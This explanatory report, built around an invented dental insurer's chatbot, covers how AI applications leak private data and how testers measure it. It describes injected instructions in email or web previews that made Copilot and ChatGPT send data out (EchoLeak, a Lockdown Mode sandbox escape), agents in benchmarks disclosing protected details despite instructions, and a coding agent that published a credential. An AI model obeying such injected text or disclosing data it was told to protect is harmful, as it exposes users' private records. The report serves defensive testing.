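Pictures are a less obvious route. To display one, the chat window requests it from the server named in the picture's address, and that server receives the whole address. Any private text in the address therefore leaves when the picture loads, without a click. An ordinary link normally sends nothing until somebody clicks it, unless the software fetches a preview. Larkfield's moderation rail reads these addresses because they are part of the reply, but it checks for hateful or violent content, so it would not flag a diagnosis in an address.

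Besides the conversation, logs often hold retrieved passages and tool results that never reached the reply. Developers, support staff or an outside monitoring company may be able to read the logs. If a rail masks Daniel's name in a reply, the name may still be in a log that recorded the model's original output.

| Route | Which of Larkfield's rails inspect it? | Where a check could go |
|---|---|---|
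| Emails and other tool arguments | None | An execution rail, or the tool itself |
| Searches in an outside directory | None | An execution rail, or the tool itself |
| Picture and link addresses | The moderation rail, for harmful content only | The chat window, which could load pictures only from approved sites |
| Logs | None | The logging software, which could mask data before storing it |
| The company that runs the model | The input rails check Maya's message, but not retrieved notes or tool results | The step that assembles the model's input |

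By the time the moderation rail can block the chatbot's last message, the email has gone out and the model company has received the claim note.

### How testers observe these routes

A tester at Larkfield can replace the email tool with a stand-in that records every call and sends nothing. She lists a medication for an invented member, asks the chatbot to email the member's employer an appointment date, and compares the recorded arguments with what the task needed. She has to check the recipient as well as the text, because an email to the surgeon should include the medication.

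Recorded calls show what the model tried to send through known tools, but not what the chat window or another part of the software did afterwards. To detect later requests, testers use destinations they control, such as a mailbox or a web server with an address they use for nothing else. When a request arrives, its time and source help show whether it came from the member's browser, Larkfield's own server or the model company. If nothing arrives, the model may not have produced the address, or a network rule may have stopped the request. The tester can check the model's output to see which happened.

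To learn what happens inside a company that doesn't share its records, a tester can plant a secret that raises an alarm whenever anyone tries to use it. Neither of the previous methods can show this. One common type of planted secret is a working key to an empty cloud account, whose log records every attempt to use the key. If the tester puts each key in only one prompt, the log entry also shows which prompt someone read.

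The planted codes in earlier tests work only if the tester finds them in a reply, whereas the key reveals a leak when someone tries it. A person who copies the prompt but never tries the key goes undetected. Most of Larkfield's data also produces no signal when it is used. For example, someone can read about Daniel's missed payment without doing anything a tester could detect.

### EchoLeak and the Lockdown Mode flaw

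In June 2025, Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's work files and email. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could put information from the employee's files in a web address that the software then fetched. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. The researchers found ways around Copilot's existing checks for injected instructions and outside links. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

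EchoLeak required an assistant that had access to private data, read text from strangers, and could send information out. Willison (2026) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Larkfield's chatbot would meet all three conditions if it also read documents that dentists upload.

OpenAI tried to remove the third condition with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who need extra protection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes fixed restrictions that do not depend on the model's judgment. For example, web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the setting also disables agent mode, deep research, image retrieval, file downloads and network access in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.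 The setting aims only to stop data from leaving, and OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes, acknowledges that injected instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers.

The security company Check Point found that crafted content in ChatGPT's web page previews could get around Lockdown Mode and send chat data out, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the user's entire chat history was at risk. The preview was supposed to run in a sandbox, an area with limited access to everything else, but a pop-up window could escape from it.

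OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026, and Check Point confirmed in a retest that the fix worked (Duggan, 2026, *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*). Users did not have to install anything.

Blocking the exits is still sensible because, unlike the possible injections, a developer can list them all and test them. But the list has to include every part of the program that can open a network connection, which at Larkfield means the chat window as well as the tools.

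Restricting the chat window alone would not be enough either, because an agent that browses the web can send data out without displaying anything to the user. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which browses the web for the user. Attackers could have used it to extract data from Gmail accounts that users had linked to ChatGPT.

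### When the outside provider leaks

Researchers found the flaws in the Microsoft and OpenAI cases. In several 2026 incidents, intruders obtained real data from companies that run models for other businesses.

NEAR AI (2026), which hosts models and agents, reported that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The intruder downloaded account details of about 100 users, and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. On November 8, the intruder could also have watched users' requests as one server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. Logs made the damage worse because they contained two customers' access keys. NEAR AI fixed the flaw and revoked the keys. It found no sign that the intruder had read stored conversations from its discontinued Private Chat service.

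Together AI, another hosting company, leaked prompts that it had kept for software testing. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, summarises the company's notice of November 21. An AI coding agent published a credential in a public code repository, and someone used it to download samples of customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The leak did not come through a chatbot's replies, and a customer's guardrails could not have prevented it.

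People may not know which company holds their conversations. In *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, Ofonagoro (2026) reports that a breach at the hosting company Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in a note-taking program. Many Notion users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

### Two million planted prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) is the industrial security company Dragos's own report on a much larger test of what providers do with prompts. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and planted credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service.

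KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how the team traced a leak by putting each secret in only one request. An attempt to use a secret therefore identified the exact prompt, model, privacy setting and router (a service, such as OpenRouter, that forwards requests to other companies). The team also used picture links and error messages to work out which systems a request had passed through. Of the about 2,000 routes it traced, several hundred included a system it could not identify.

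Dragos found evidence that attackers were stealing data from three unnamed hosting providers. None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took a couple of hundred of the keys Dragos had planted in AI prompts, during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of them within hours. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the providers were processing real customers' requests at the time. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

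Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, though no provider has confirmed this. Customers can often ask for "zero data retention", which means that the provider does not routinely store prompts and replies after processing them. This setting might not help if attackers copy requests on arrival, because they don't need a stored copy. Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches had this setting.

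Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace that gives each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers recorded customers' prompts, and people then manually tried the links and passwords planted in them. Dragos also found a router that forwarded some requests to the marketplace without disclosure. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, notes that every company that handles a request can read the whole prompt and reply. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software that keeps secrets out of prompts, but Dragos makes the same point.

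One Chinese AI laboratory's systems fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. A fetched link proves that a system extracted the link from the prompt, but not that a person read the prompt or that the laboratory kept it.

The evidence of storage is better for one prompt. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent it, someone posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy, even if they were the provider's staff investigating the report.

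Dragos does not name the laboratory. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises a notice that the Chinese developer MiniMax published on November 24 about similar behavior in its own systems. According to MiniMax, a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and visited some of them automatically. Some of these requests had zero data retention. MiniMax turned the system off on the routes where it had confirmed the problem and deleted the links from its security logs. It found no sign that prompts or replies had otherwise reached third parties.

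OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Some of the labels were withdrawn as a precaution. OpenRouter also notified customers who might have been affected and began adapting the planted-secret test for regular use. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has said whether the three removed providers are the three that Dragos found.

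These results don't give a leak rate for AI providers. The couple of hundred keys stolen in October were about 0.01 percent of all the prompts, but in those short periods the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to that provider. A test run a week earlier might have found nothing. There may also have been more than three breaches, because Dragos could not detect a thief who ignored the keys and links.

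The study tested how providers handle prompts, which no chatbot guardrail controls. Even with a perfect output rail, Larkfield would expose Daniel's record if its search put his note in Maya's prompt and an intruder copied that prompt. Larkfield can choose its provider and limit what it sends. According to Dragos, dealing directly with the company that runs the model carries the least exposure, but Dragos also recorded large American providers fetching links after a request.

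### Do agents share only what a task requires?

An email tool sends whatever the model writes, so the model's judgment matters even when every system works as intended. Researchers test this judgment by giving an agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps) private information and a task that involves other people or agents.

The first version of *MAGPIE* (June 2025) has agents negotiate with one another. Each agent has public information that it may share freely and private information that carries a penalty if disclosed. The penalty also applies if another agent could infer the private information from several messages. A program can check whether the agents completed the task.

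The researchers also asked models directly which information was private. GPT-4o wrongly classed private items as shareable 25.2 percent of the time, but in conversation it disclosed private information in 59.9 percent of cases, despite instructions to protect it. The two figures measure different things and can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that a model can recognise a detail as private and still disclose it while pursuing a goal. So Larkfield would learn little from asking its chatbot whether a diagnosis is confidential.

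A second version of *MAGPIE* (2025) followed in October, with 200 scenarios in areas such as admissions and resource division, none involving malicious agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed up to 50.7 percent of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1 percent, again despite instructions not to. Both models now have successors.

The private information is part of the task, so these figures do not measure needless disclosure. The designers made every scenario solvable if the agents know one another's private information. Gupta and colleagues point out that withholding it is therefore meant to block an agreement. They also note that the benchmark assigns a penalty to each item instead of judging who may receive it.

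Suppose Larkfield's agent arranges Maya's tooth extraction with her oral surgeon's agent. A test with a fixed penalty for mentioning her blood thinners would count telling the surgeon as a leak and penalize it as much as telling her employer.

In a test with only two agents, "hidden from the other agent" and "inappropriate to share" mean the same thing, as Gupta and colleagues observe. Larkfield's test would therefore need at least a surgeon and an employer, so that the same fact is appropriate to share with one but not the other.

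*Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) studies a less cooperative situation, in which one agent has strict instructions to protect private details and a second agent questions it over several turns, adapting to its answers. The researchers record when information comes out and track what the questioner believes about the protected details throughout, so they can detect a gradual leak in which no single answer states the secret. They found disclosures that defences designed for single messages did not stop.

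## Can refusals, response times or traffic patterns reveal information?

Refusals, response times and network traffic can all reveal a protected fact if they vary depending on that fact, even when no reply contains it. For a company like Larkfield, refusals are the most practical risk, because anyone who can use the chatbot can compare them. Response times matter mainly where customers share a provider's cache, and traffic patterns help only someone who can watch the user's network connection.

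### A refusal that confirms who is a customer

Suppose Larkfield has fixed its lookup tool, and the chatbot now refuses to discuss other members' claims. A member asks about Daniel Reyes's claim, and the chatbot answers, "I can't discuss another member's claims." She then asks about Peter Vance, a name she made up, and it answers, "I have no record of anyone with that name."

Neither reply contains anything from Daniel's file, but together they show that he is a customer. A fraudster could use that to write him a convincing email about his dental cover. The same two replies from an addiction clinic's chatbot would reveal something about his health.

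*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2014) studies the same problem in databases that refuse some queries to protect their data. If a database uses the protected data to decide whether to refuse, the refusal can reveal some of that data. The paper's solution is to decide using only information the person asking already has. Larkfield could do the same by refusing every question about a claim outside the member's own account without first searching for the claim. Questions about Daniel and Peter Vance would then get the same answer.

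### Comparing matched cases

Testers look for such differences with matched cases, two versions of a situation that differ only in the protected fact. A tester at Larkfield could make two copies of the test database, one with a record for the invented member Luis and one without, and ask the chatbot the same questions about him with each. She would then compare the wording of the replies, whether the chatbot refused, and how long it took. Asking about two different people would be a weaker test, because the names themselves might affect the replies.

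She then needs to know whether an observer could tell from this behavior which copy produced it. He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, set this up as a game. The software picks one of the two versions at random, and an observer who knows both versions sees the resulting behavior and guesses which one it was. The observer's advantage is:

advantage = |2 × share of correct guesses − 1|

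An observer's advantage is 0 if they learn nothing and are right half the time, and 1 if they are always right, as with the replies about Daniel and Peter Vance.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, provides a measured example. Each system prompt described a service, such as a health insurer's, and contained the records of three invented people. It forbade the model to give one person's data to another. The signed-in user asked whether one of the others had a mental-health diagnosis, and the test repeated the question with a twin record in which only the diagnosis was different. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75 percent of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25 percent of people without one. For 100 people in each group, that gives:

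| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with a psychiatric diagnosis | 75 | 25 |
| 100 people without one | 25 | 75 |

An observer who treats every refusal as a sign of a diagnosis would classify 150 of the 200 people correctly, or 75 percent. The advantage is |2 × 0.75 − 1|, or 0.5. The observer could do better by reading the answers, since most people without a diagnosis got a "no".

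The measure assumes that both versions are equally likely. If only 100 of 1,000 members had such a diagnosis, the model would refuse for 75 of them and for 225 of the other 900. A refusal would then raise the probability of a diagnosis from 10 to 25 percent. An insurer should not reveal that much, even though it doesn't prove the diagnosis.

The model checked the diagnosis in its reasoning before refusing, which is the mistake Kenthapadi and colleagues describe. A test of direct requests would have missed this, because turning reasoning on cut the model's leaks on those requests from 13 to 1 percent. But on questions like the one about mental health, it raised the share of twin pairs the model answered correctly from 25 to 69 percent. Gemma 4 31B answered only 4 percent of these questions with reasoning on, so its refusals could reveal very little. The models had no outside guardrails and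 received everyone's records in the prompt. A permission check that kept other people's records out of the prompt would prevent this kind of leak, because the model would never receive the diagnosis.

Users' refusals can reveal facts in the same way. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of agents with memory, found that users were more likely to decline to discuss a sensitive fact, such as being unemployed or having no health insurance, when it was true of them. After a refusal, the agent's next guess shifted towards the sensitive answer.

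Chatbots also vary their replies at random, so one difference between two replies proves little. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), which studies a related problem in security tests, explains that the evidence has to be statistical when identical runs can differ. Someone guessing at random would be right at least 60 times out of 100 about 3 percent of the time. A test with 100 guesses can therefore detect an advantage of about 0.2, but a much smaller one could be mistaken for luck. *AgentSecBench* (2026) includes matched controls and an estimate of the observer's advantage in its tests of AI agents.

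### Why content filters miss it

A content filter checks one reply at a time. "I can't discuss another member's claims" is acceptable on its own, and it reveals that Daniel is a member only because the chatbot would have answered differently about a non-member. The filter doesn't have that other answer to compare. A plain "no" to the question about mental health also contains no name or number for the filter to detect.

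He and colleagues measured how much a content check can miss. Their shopping agent, running on Qwen3-8B, received requests mixed with private background about the user. A second model was given what the store saw and had to guess which of two backgrounds was real. Its advantage was 0.56, meaning it was right 78 percent of the time, and instructing the agent to protect privacy did not lower that advantage. Even in sessions that an LLM judge found free of disclosures, the advantage was 0.23 to 0.29. The agent often replaced a private fact with a vague phrase. For example, after one user mentioned a spouse's gender transition, the agent told the store's assistant that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

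A stricter judge might have caught that phrase. But when the researchers trained the agent to avoid whatever the judge flagged, flagged disclosures fell to 2 percent while the advantage stayed between 0.31 and 0.88. The advantage reached zero only when the agent stopped answering the store's assistant.

A secret can influence even unrelated text. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, used a model's lists of random numbers to identify which of four PINs, if any, its prompt contained. They were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, but their method required a copy of the model.

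Testers can miss leaks if they count every refusal as safe. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), 52 of 895 trials disclosed a protected value in the final answer, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted the value. A content filter could catch these refusals.

### Response times and shared caches

Even if Larkfield uses the same refusal for everyone, the response time may differ. A chatbot that searches for a record and then refuses could take longer for a real member than for an invented one. Network delays would hide a small difference in a single message, but averaging response times over many messages could reveal it.

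Published audits of response times have concentrated on prompt caching, in which a provider saves the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way. If two customers share this cache, one can infer from a faster reply that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Unlike in the ChatGPT bug of 2023, neither customer receives any of the other's text.

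In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared 250 response times for prompts that began the same way as an earlier request, where a cache could speed up the reply, with 250 for new prompts. Without caching, the two sets of times should be similar.

The researchers used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 80 percent of the first set arrived within half a second but only 30 percent of the second did, the gap at that point would be 50 percentage points. They reported caching only when the chance of seeing at least as large a gap without caching was less than one in 100 million.

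The researchers found caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model. GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within a customer's own organisation, which matched OpenAI's documentation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. The timing test can miss a cache. It found no difference in response times at DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's responses showed that it was using one.

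An outsider would have learned little from these caches unless they already had a good guess at the prompt. A rival with a suspected copy of Larkfield's system prompt might have confirmed that someone was using it. Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts in practice.

Later audits found the problem again at gateways such as OpenRouter. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept accounts separate when customers used them directly, but not when requests went through OpenRouter, which used its own credentials for everyone. Accounts were separate again when customers supplied their own provider keys.

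*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 model listings tested on OpenRouter. Those 12 carried about a third of the eligible traffic. The researchers did not need to time the responses, because the responses reported how many tokens had come from the cache. On one route, they also recovered a short text they had planted from a second account of their own. The text held only 16 bits, as much information as a random number between 1 and 65,536, and recovering it depended on steady routing and precise token counts. Reading another customer's text is therefore possible in narrow conditions, but confirming that a customer sent a known text is much easier.

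The risk also varies with the model and the application. Caching saves more time on larger models, which makes the difference in response time easier to measure. In *Mirage* (2026), the success rate of one timing attack on undefended servers ranged from 6 percent with a small model to 92 percent with a larger one. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) considers agents and coding assistants the more serious cases because their prompts share long and sensitive beginnings. Larkfield's members cannot choose how the full prompt begins, so the company's main concern would be other customers of its provider or gateway.

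### Whisper Leak

A streamed reply travels as a series of small encrypted pieces. Encryption hides the words but not the pieces' sizes or the time between them. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested whether an observer could use these patterns to tell what a conversation is about. The observer could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

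The researchers recorded traffic from 28 models, using 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering and 11,716 other questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering topic and tested them on wordings left out of the training. The main score summarises precision across all levels of recall, and random guessing would score about 50 percent. The best classifier scored above 98 percent for 12 models and above 97 percent for 17. (The paper's text reports all 17 above 98 percent, but its detailed results show only 12.) The lowest score was 71 percent, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

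Conversations about money laundering are much rarer in real traffic than in this test, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to one such conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could identify a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms.

That projection is less certain than it sounds because the test appears to have included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations per model. One false alarm among that many would produce the 10.5 percent precision reported for several models at 50 percent recall. Even with no false alarms in 2,300 conversations, the true rate could be 13 in 10,000, and at that rate almost every alarm would be wrong. The Quora questions also covered many subjects, so the test does not show whether an observer could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion. Microsoft's blog post about the study,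 *Whisper Leak* (2025), acknowledges that the precision figures are projections but describes the threat as practical.

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to the streamed pieces, and Mistral does something similar. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, the random text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent.

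Microsoft judges that its fix leaves no practical risk, although the drop looks small. The main results give this some support, since every model that scored below 97 percent had a projected precision of 1.5 percent or less when the observer tried to catch a fifth of the target conversations. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the method outside research.

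*NetEcho* (2025), however, examined such defences in seven settings and reports reconstructing both sides of conversations with an average success rate of 95 percent. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), NetEcho's approach relies on the specialised vocabulary of fields such as medicine and law. These fields could include dental claims.

For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. Their classifier sorted users' requests into six kinds and was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent by chance. The kinds were broad, such as coding or summarising, and each had only ten different prompts. They ran the models on their own server, so the results do not show whether the commercial fixes work.

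For most of Larkfield's members, this is a smaller risk than a careless refusal, but a member on an employer's network might reasonably worry about it. Checking the text of a reply cannot help, because there may be nothing wrong with the text. Sending each reply in one piece would hide most of the pattern and give the output rail time to finish, though members would wait longer to see anything.

### What refusals teach about a guard's rules

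OWASP notes that users can work out many of a chatbot's rules from what it refuses. Revealing most rules does little harm. For example, the refusal "I can only help with dental insurance" reveals the topical rail and saves the member some time.

The leak is more serious when the rule depends on confidential data. If Larkfield blocked replies that matched its training transcripts, a blocked reply would suggest that its text appeared in one of them. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found that such a filter can reduce privacy, because outsiders can use it to determine almost perfectly whether a text was in the training data. Someone who had guessed the wording of Daniel's transcript might be able to confirm it.

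A uniform refusal reveals less. OWASP describes a system prompt that tells the model to answer every request about another user with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request". This hides who is a customer only if the chatbot gives the same reply, in about the same time, to requests about people who are not customers. The drawback is that Maya, who mistyped her claim number, will not learn what went wrong.

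Larkfield could instead reply, "I can't find that claim in your account. Please check the number." That reply is true whether the number belongs to Daniel or to nobody, so it helps Maya without revealing anything about him.

The conflict is harder to avoid when the explanation would reveal the rule. If a member asks why a $450 claim is taking longer than the last one, the full answer includes the $400 threshold. Larkfield could say only that a person is reviewing the claim. It could also review some smaller claims at random, so that a dishonest dentist who worked out the threshold couldn't count on avoiding review.

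## How do published guides and tools test a whole application?

In the published guides, testers send ordinary and hostile requests to the whole application the same way its users do, with the guardrails on. They then test the parts separately to find the cause of each leak. Open-source tools can automate much of the sending and scoring, but the tester still has to decide what is private and who may see it.

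### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

OWASP, the non-profit behind the list of ten risks, published its *AI Testing Guide* in November 2025. Its repository holds 32 tests, grouped into applications, models, infrastructure and data. Seven concern leaks of data or instructions. Four of these cover training data, membership inference, reconstruction of data from a model, and data taken from a running system. The other three test the application itself. The table is based on GitHub user mastepanoski's summary in *owasp-ai-testing*.

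| Test | What the tester does | Signs of failure | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data leak | Tries to obtain personal data, credentials and business secrets, including from other sessions | Any of these appears in a reply | Clean the training data, filter replies, keep sessions separate |
| Input leakage | Enters sensitive text, then looks for it in later sessions, other accounts, logs and caches | Another user can reach the text, or a log stores it unmasked | Keep sessions and client companies separate, mask or encrypt logs, delete old inputs |
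| Prompt disclosure | Tries to obtain the system prompt or infer it from the chatbot's behavior | The reply contains instructions or configuration details, or the behavior gives them away | Keep secrets out of the prompt, enforce rules in the application, tell the model to refuse |

At Larkfield, the first test should count data as leaked only if the signed-in member isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise the chatbot would fail for telling Daniel about his own payment plan.

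Telling the model to refuse is a weak remedy for prompt disclosure, as Serpa and colleagues' audit showed.

OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, meaning it is at an early stage. OWASP also publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard*, which it describes as a catalogue of testable security requirements. A company can use the catalogue to decide what its application must do and the guide to check whether it does.

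### Singapore's starter kit and NIST's framework

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers similar ground in more practical detail. Its voluntary guidelines draw on tests by more than 30 companies, and data leakage is one of the five risks it addresses.

IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some other risks but none for leakage, because the protected data differ between applications. A bank's chatbot might be allowed to give a service representative a customer's account number but not their home address. Most of the test questions should therefore concern specific information that the application can reach. A few general questions can show whether the chatbot makes up private details.

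Besides the leak rate, IMDA suggests measuring how often the chatbot tries to comply with an improper request. If Larkfield's chatbot agrees to give Maya another member's address but gets it wrong, it has not leaked the address, though its attempt to comply is still a useful warning.

IMDA aligned the kit with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), particularly the first two parts of its "Measure" function. There, NIST asks organisations to choose suitable measures, evaluate the system with them and document the results. The evaluation includes security and privacy risks. The framework is voluntary and applies to AI systems of every kind, so it leaves a company like Larkfield to choose its own tests.

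In the kit, IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers are enough to find common faults, but 50 independent attempts without a leak are still consistent with a leak rate of about 6 percent. IMDA also estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, which is too low. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only about 63 percent, and 99.99 percent confidence would take about 92,000.

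### What garak, PyRIT and promptfoo automate

Three widely used open-source tools can run large numbers of tests. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of a separate online guide called the AI Exchange, includes a review of them from September 2024. The last column of the table lists the threats each tool covers, according to that review.

| Tool | Developer | How it works | Threats marked in 2024 |
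|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Sends prepared sets of prompts and runs detectors on the replies | Direct prompt injection |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Gives testers a code library for building attacks and scoring the replies | Direct prompt injection, evasion |
| promptfoo | The promptfoo project | Runs test cases and checks each reply against conditions the tester sets | Indirect prompt injection, evasion |

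The review did not mark any of the three as covering data disclosure. They might still find a leak, since OWASP treats getting a model to disclose sensitive data as a form of prompt injection. The review is a poor guide to what they cover today, because it relied on public documentation and all three projects were under active development. Buyers may also want to check the licence, since Promptfoo's main code was open source in 2024 but the part for simulated attacks was proprietary.

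Some tools now test specifically for leaks. *Data Privacy Exfiltration*, a documentation page from the testing company Giskard, describes a probe that checks whether sensitive data from one session can be retrieved in another. IMDA is gradually adding the starter kit's tests to Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit.

Testers still have to do a lot by hand with any of these tools. OWASP recommends pairing each test input with a way of detecting the leak. In one example, the input asks for someone's phone number and the detector searches for any series of digits. At Larkfield, that search would flag every claim number and dollar amount but miss a phone number written out in words. Searching for an invented member's phone number would be far more precise, but someone would have to invent the member first.

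The tester also has to connect the tool to the application, set up accounts for it to use and specify what each account may see. A tool connected only to the chat window can't detect private text in an email or a log.

### Why test both the application and its model?

OWASP advises testers to send inputs to the application's interface rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters. The model version, prompts, tools and permissions should match those in live use. A test of Larkfield's model alone would miss the two most important faults, which are in the lookup tool and the shared index of claim notes. It would also count leaks that an output rail might have stopped.

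IMDA describes a manufacturer whose staff used a chatbot to look up confidential product information. The security testing company Vulcan tested it in English and Chinese, using an LLM judge for most of the scoring and human reviewers for specialised terms. Guardrails that passed in English failed in Chinese. Retrieval made the answers more relevant but also gave the chatbot more to leak. IMDA doesn't report the number of attempts or the leak rates, so the case shows that guardrails can work less well in one language than another, but not how large the difference was.

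Testing the parts separately is still worthwhile, because a correct reply can hide a fault. OWASP tells testers to query the search index directly, with the credentials of different users. The index fails the test if it returns a passage that the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model later doesn't use it. For tools, OWASP similarly advises sending requests straight to the access check, without going through the model.

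At Larkfield, a tester could call the lookup tool with one invented member's login and another's claim number. That single call would show that the tool doesn't check who owns a claim. In the chat window, the same fault might go unnoticed for weeks until somebody mistyped a claim number.

### Runs with a rail on and off

A tester can find out what a rail contributes by running the same test with and without it. IMDA recommends this for any component, including the system prompt. If disclosures increase when the developer adds the system prompt, for instance, the prompt may need a complete redesign.

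Suppose Larkfield adds a sensitive-data rail to a test copy of its chatbot. The tester runs 200 conversations that could lead to a leak and 200 legitimate requests, such as a member asking about their own payment plan. The moderation rail stays on throughout. These results are invented:

| Setup | Conversations with a leak, of 200 | Legitimate requests answered properly, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Topical and sensitive-data rails on | 6 | 168 |
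| Topical rail only | 20 | 190 |
| Sensitive-data rail only | 10 | 172 |
| Neither rail | 60 | 196 |
| Chatbot refuses every message | 0 | 0 |

Adding the sensitive-data rail to the topical one prevents 14 leaks but also loses 22 useful answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the leaks contained and which answers members lost.

The topical rail and the sensitive-data rail stop many of the same leaks, so each looks less useful while the other is on. Switching off the topical rail raises the number of leaks from 6 to 10 when the sensitive-data rail is on, but from 20 to 60 when the sensitive-data rail is off. A tester who switches off one rail at a time could conclude that neither is worth keeping.

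The last row shows why the test needs legitimate requests. IMDA suggests reporting the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the chatbot refuses. The replies also need checking, since masking may leave an answer too incomplete to help.

Chatbots vary their replies, so a small difference between two runs may be due to chance. When testing an output rail, the tester can avoid this problem by saving the replies from a run without the rail, then passing them through the rail. This works for single replies. In a longer conversation, a blocked reply would change what the member writes next, so the tester has to run the whole conversation again.

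### Permission, limits and invented data

Larkfield's tester should get written permission before sending anything. The permission should list the systems, dates, accounts and maximum volume allowed for testing, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Larkfield does not own the model, so it should also check whether the model's provider allows this kind of testing.

GSE (2025), a technology company's blog post on testing, recommends giving each part of the work an owner. Security staff handle the method and access, lawyers or privacy officers set the limits for personal data, and the product owner manages the business risk. They should agree in advance which data must not appear in replies and what the final report will contain.

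GSE also recommends starting in a test environment with synthetic secrets, because otherwise the test can cause a real leak. Larkfield's test copy should contain no real members' data, but it needs the same model, prompts, rails and permissions as the live chatbot. Otherwise, the results will be for a different system. A short final run on the live chatbot, using only test accounts, can check that the two behave alike.

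The tester needs at least two invented members with similar claims, as in the permission test with Ana and Luis, and an invented password that opens nothing. IMDA warns that planted phrases can affect an application's performance, so she should use them sparingly. If she puts invented members in the live database, she must make sure that Larkfield doesn't pay their claims or count them in its accounts, and she must remove the members afterwards.

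Emails should go to a stand-in tool or a test mailbox. If a real member's data appears anyway, the tester should stop that test, record only what Larkfield needs to find the fault, and tell the privacy officer. Repeating the test to see how much more data appears would expose more people for little benefit.

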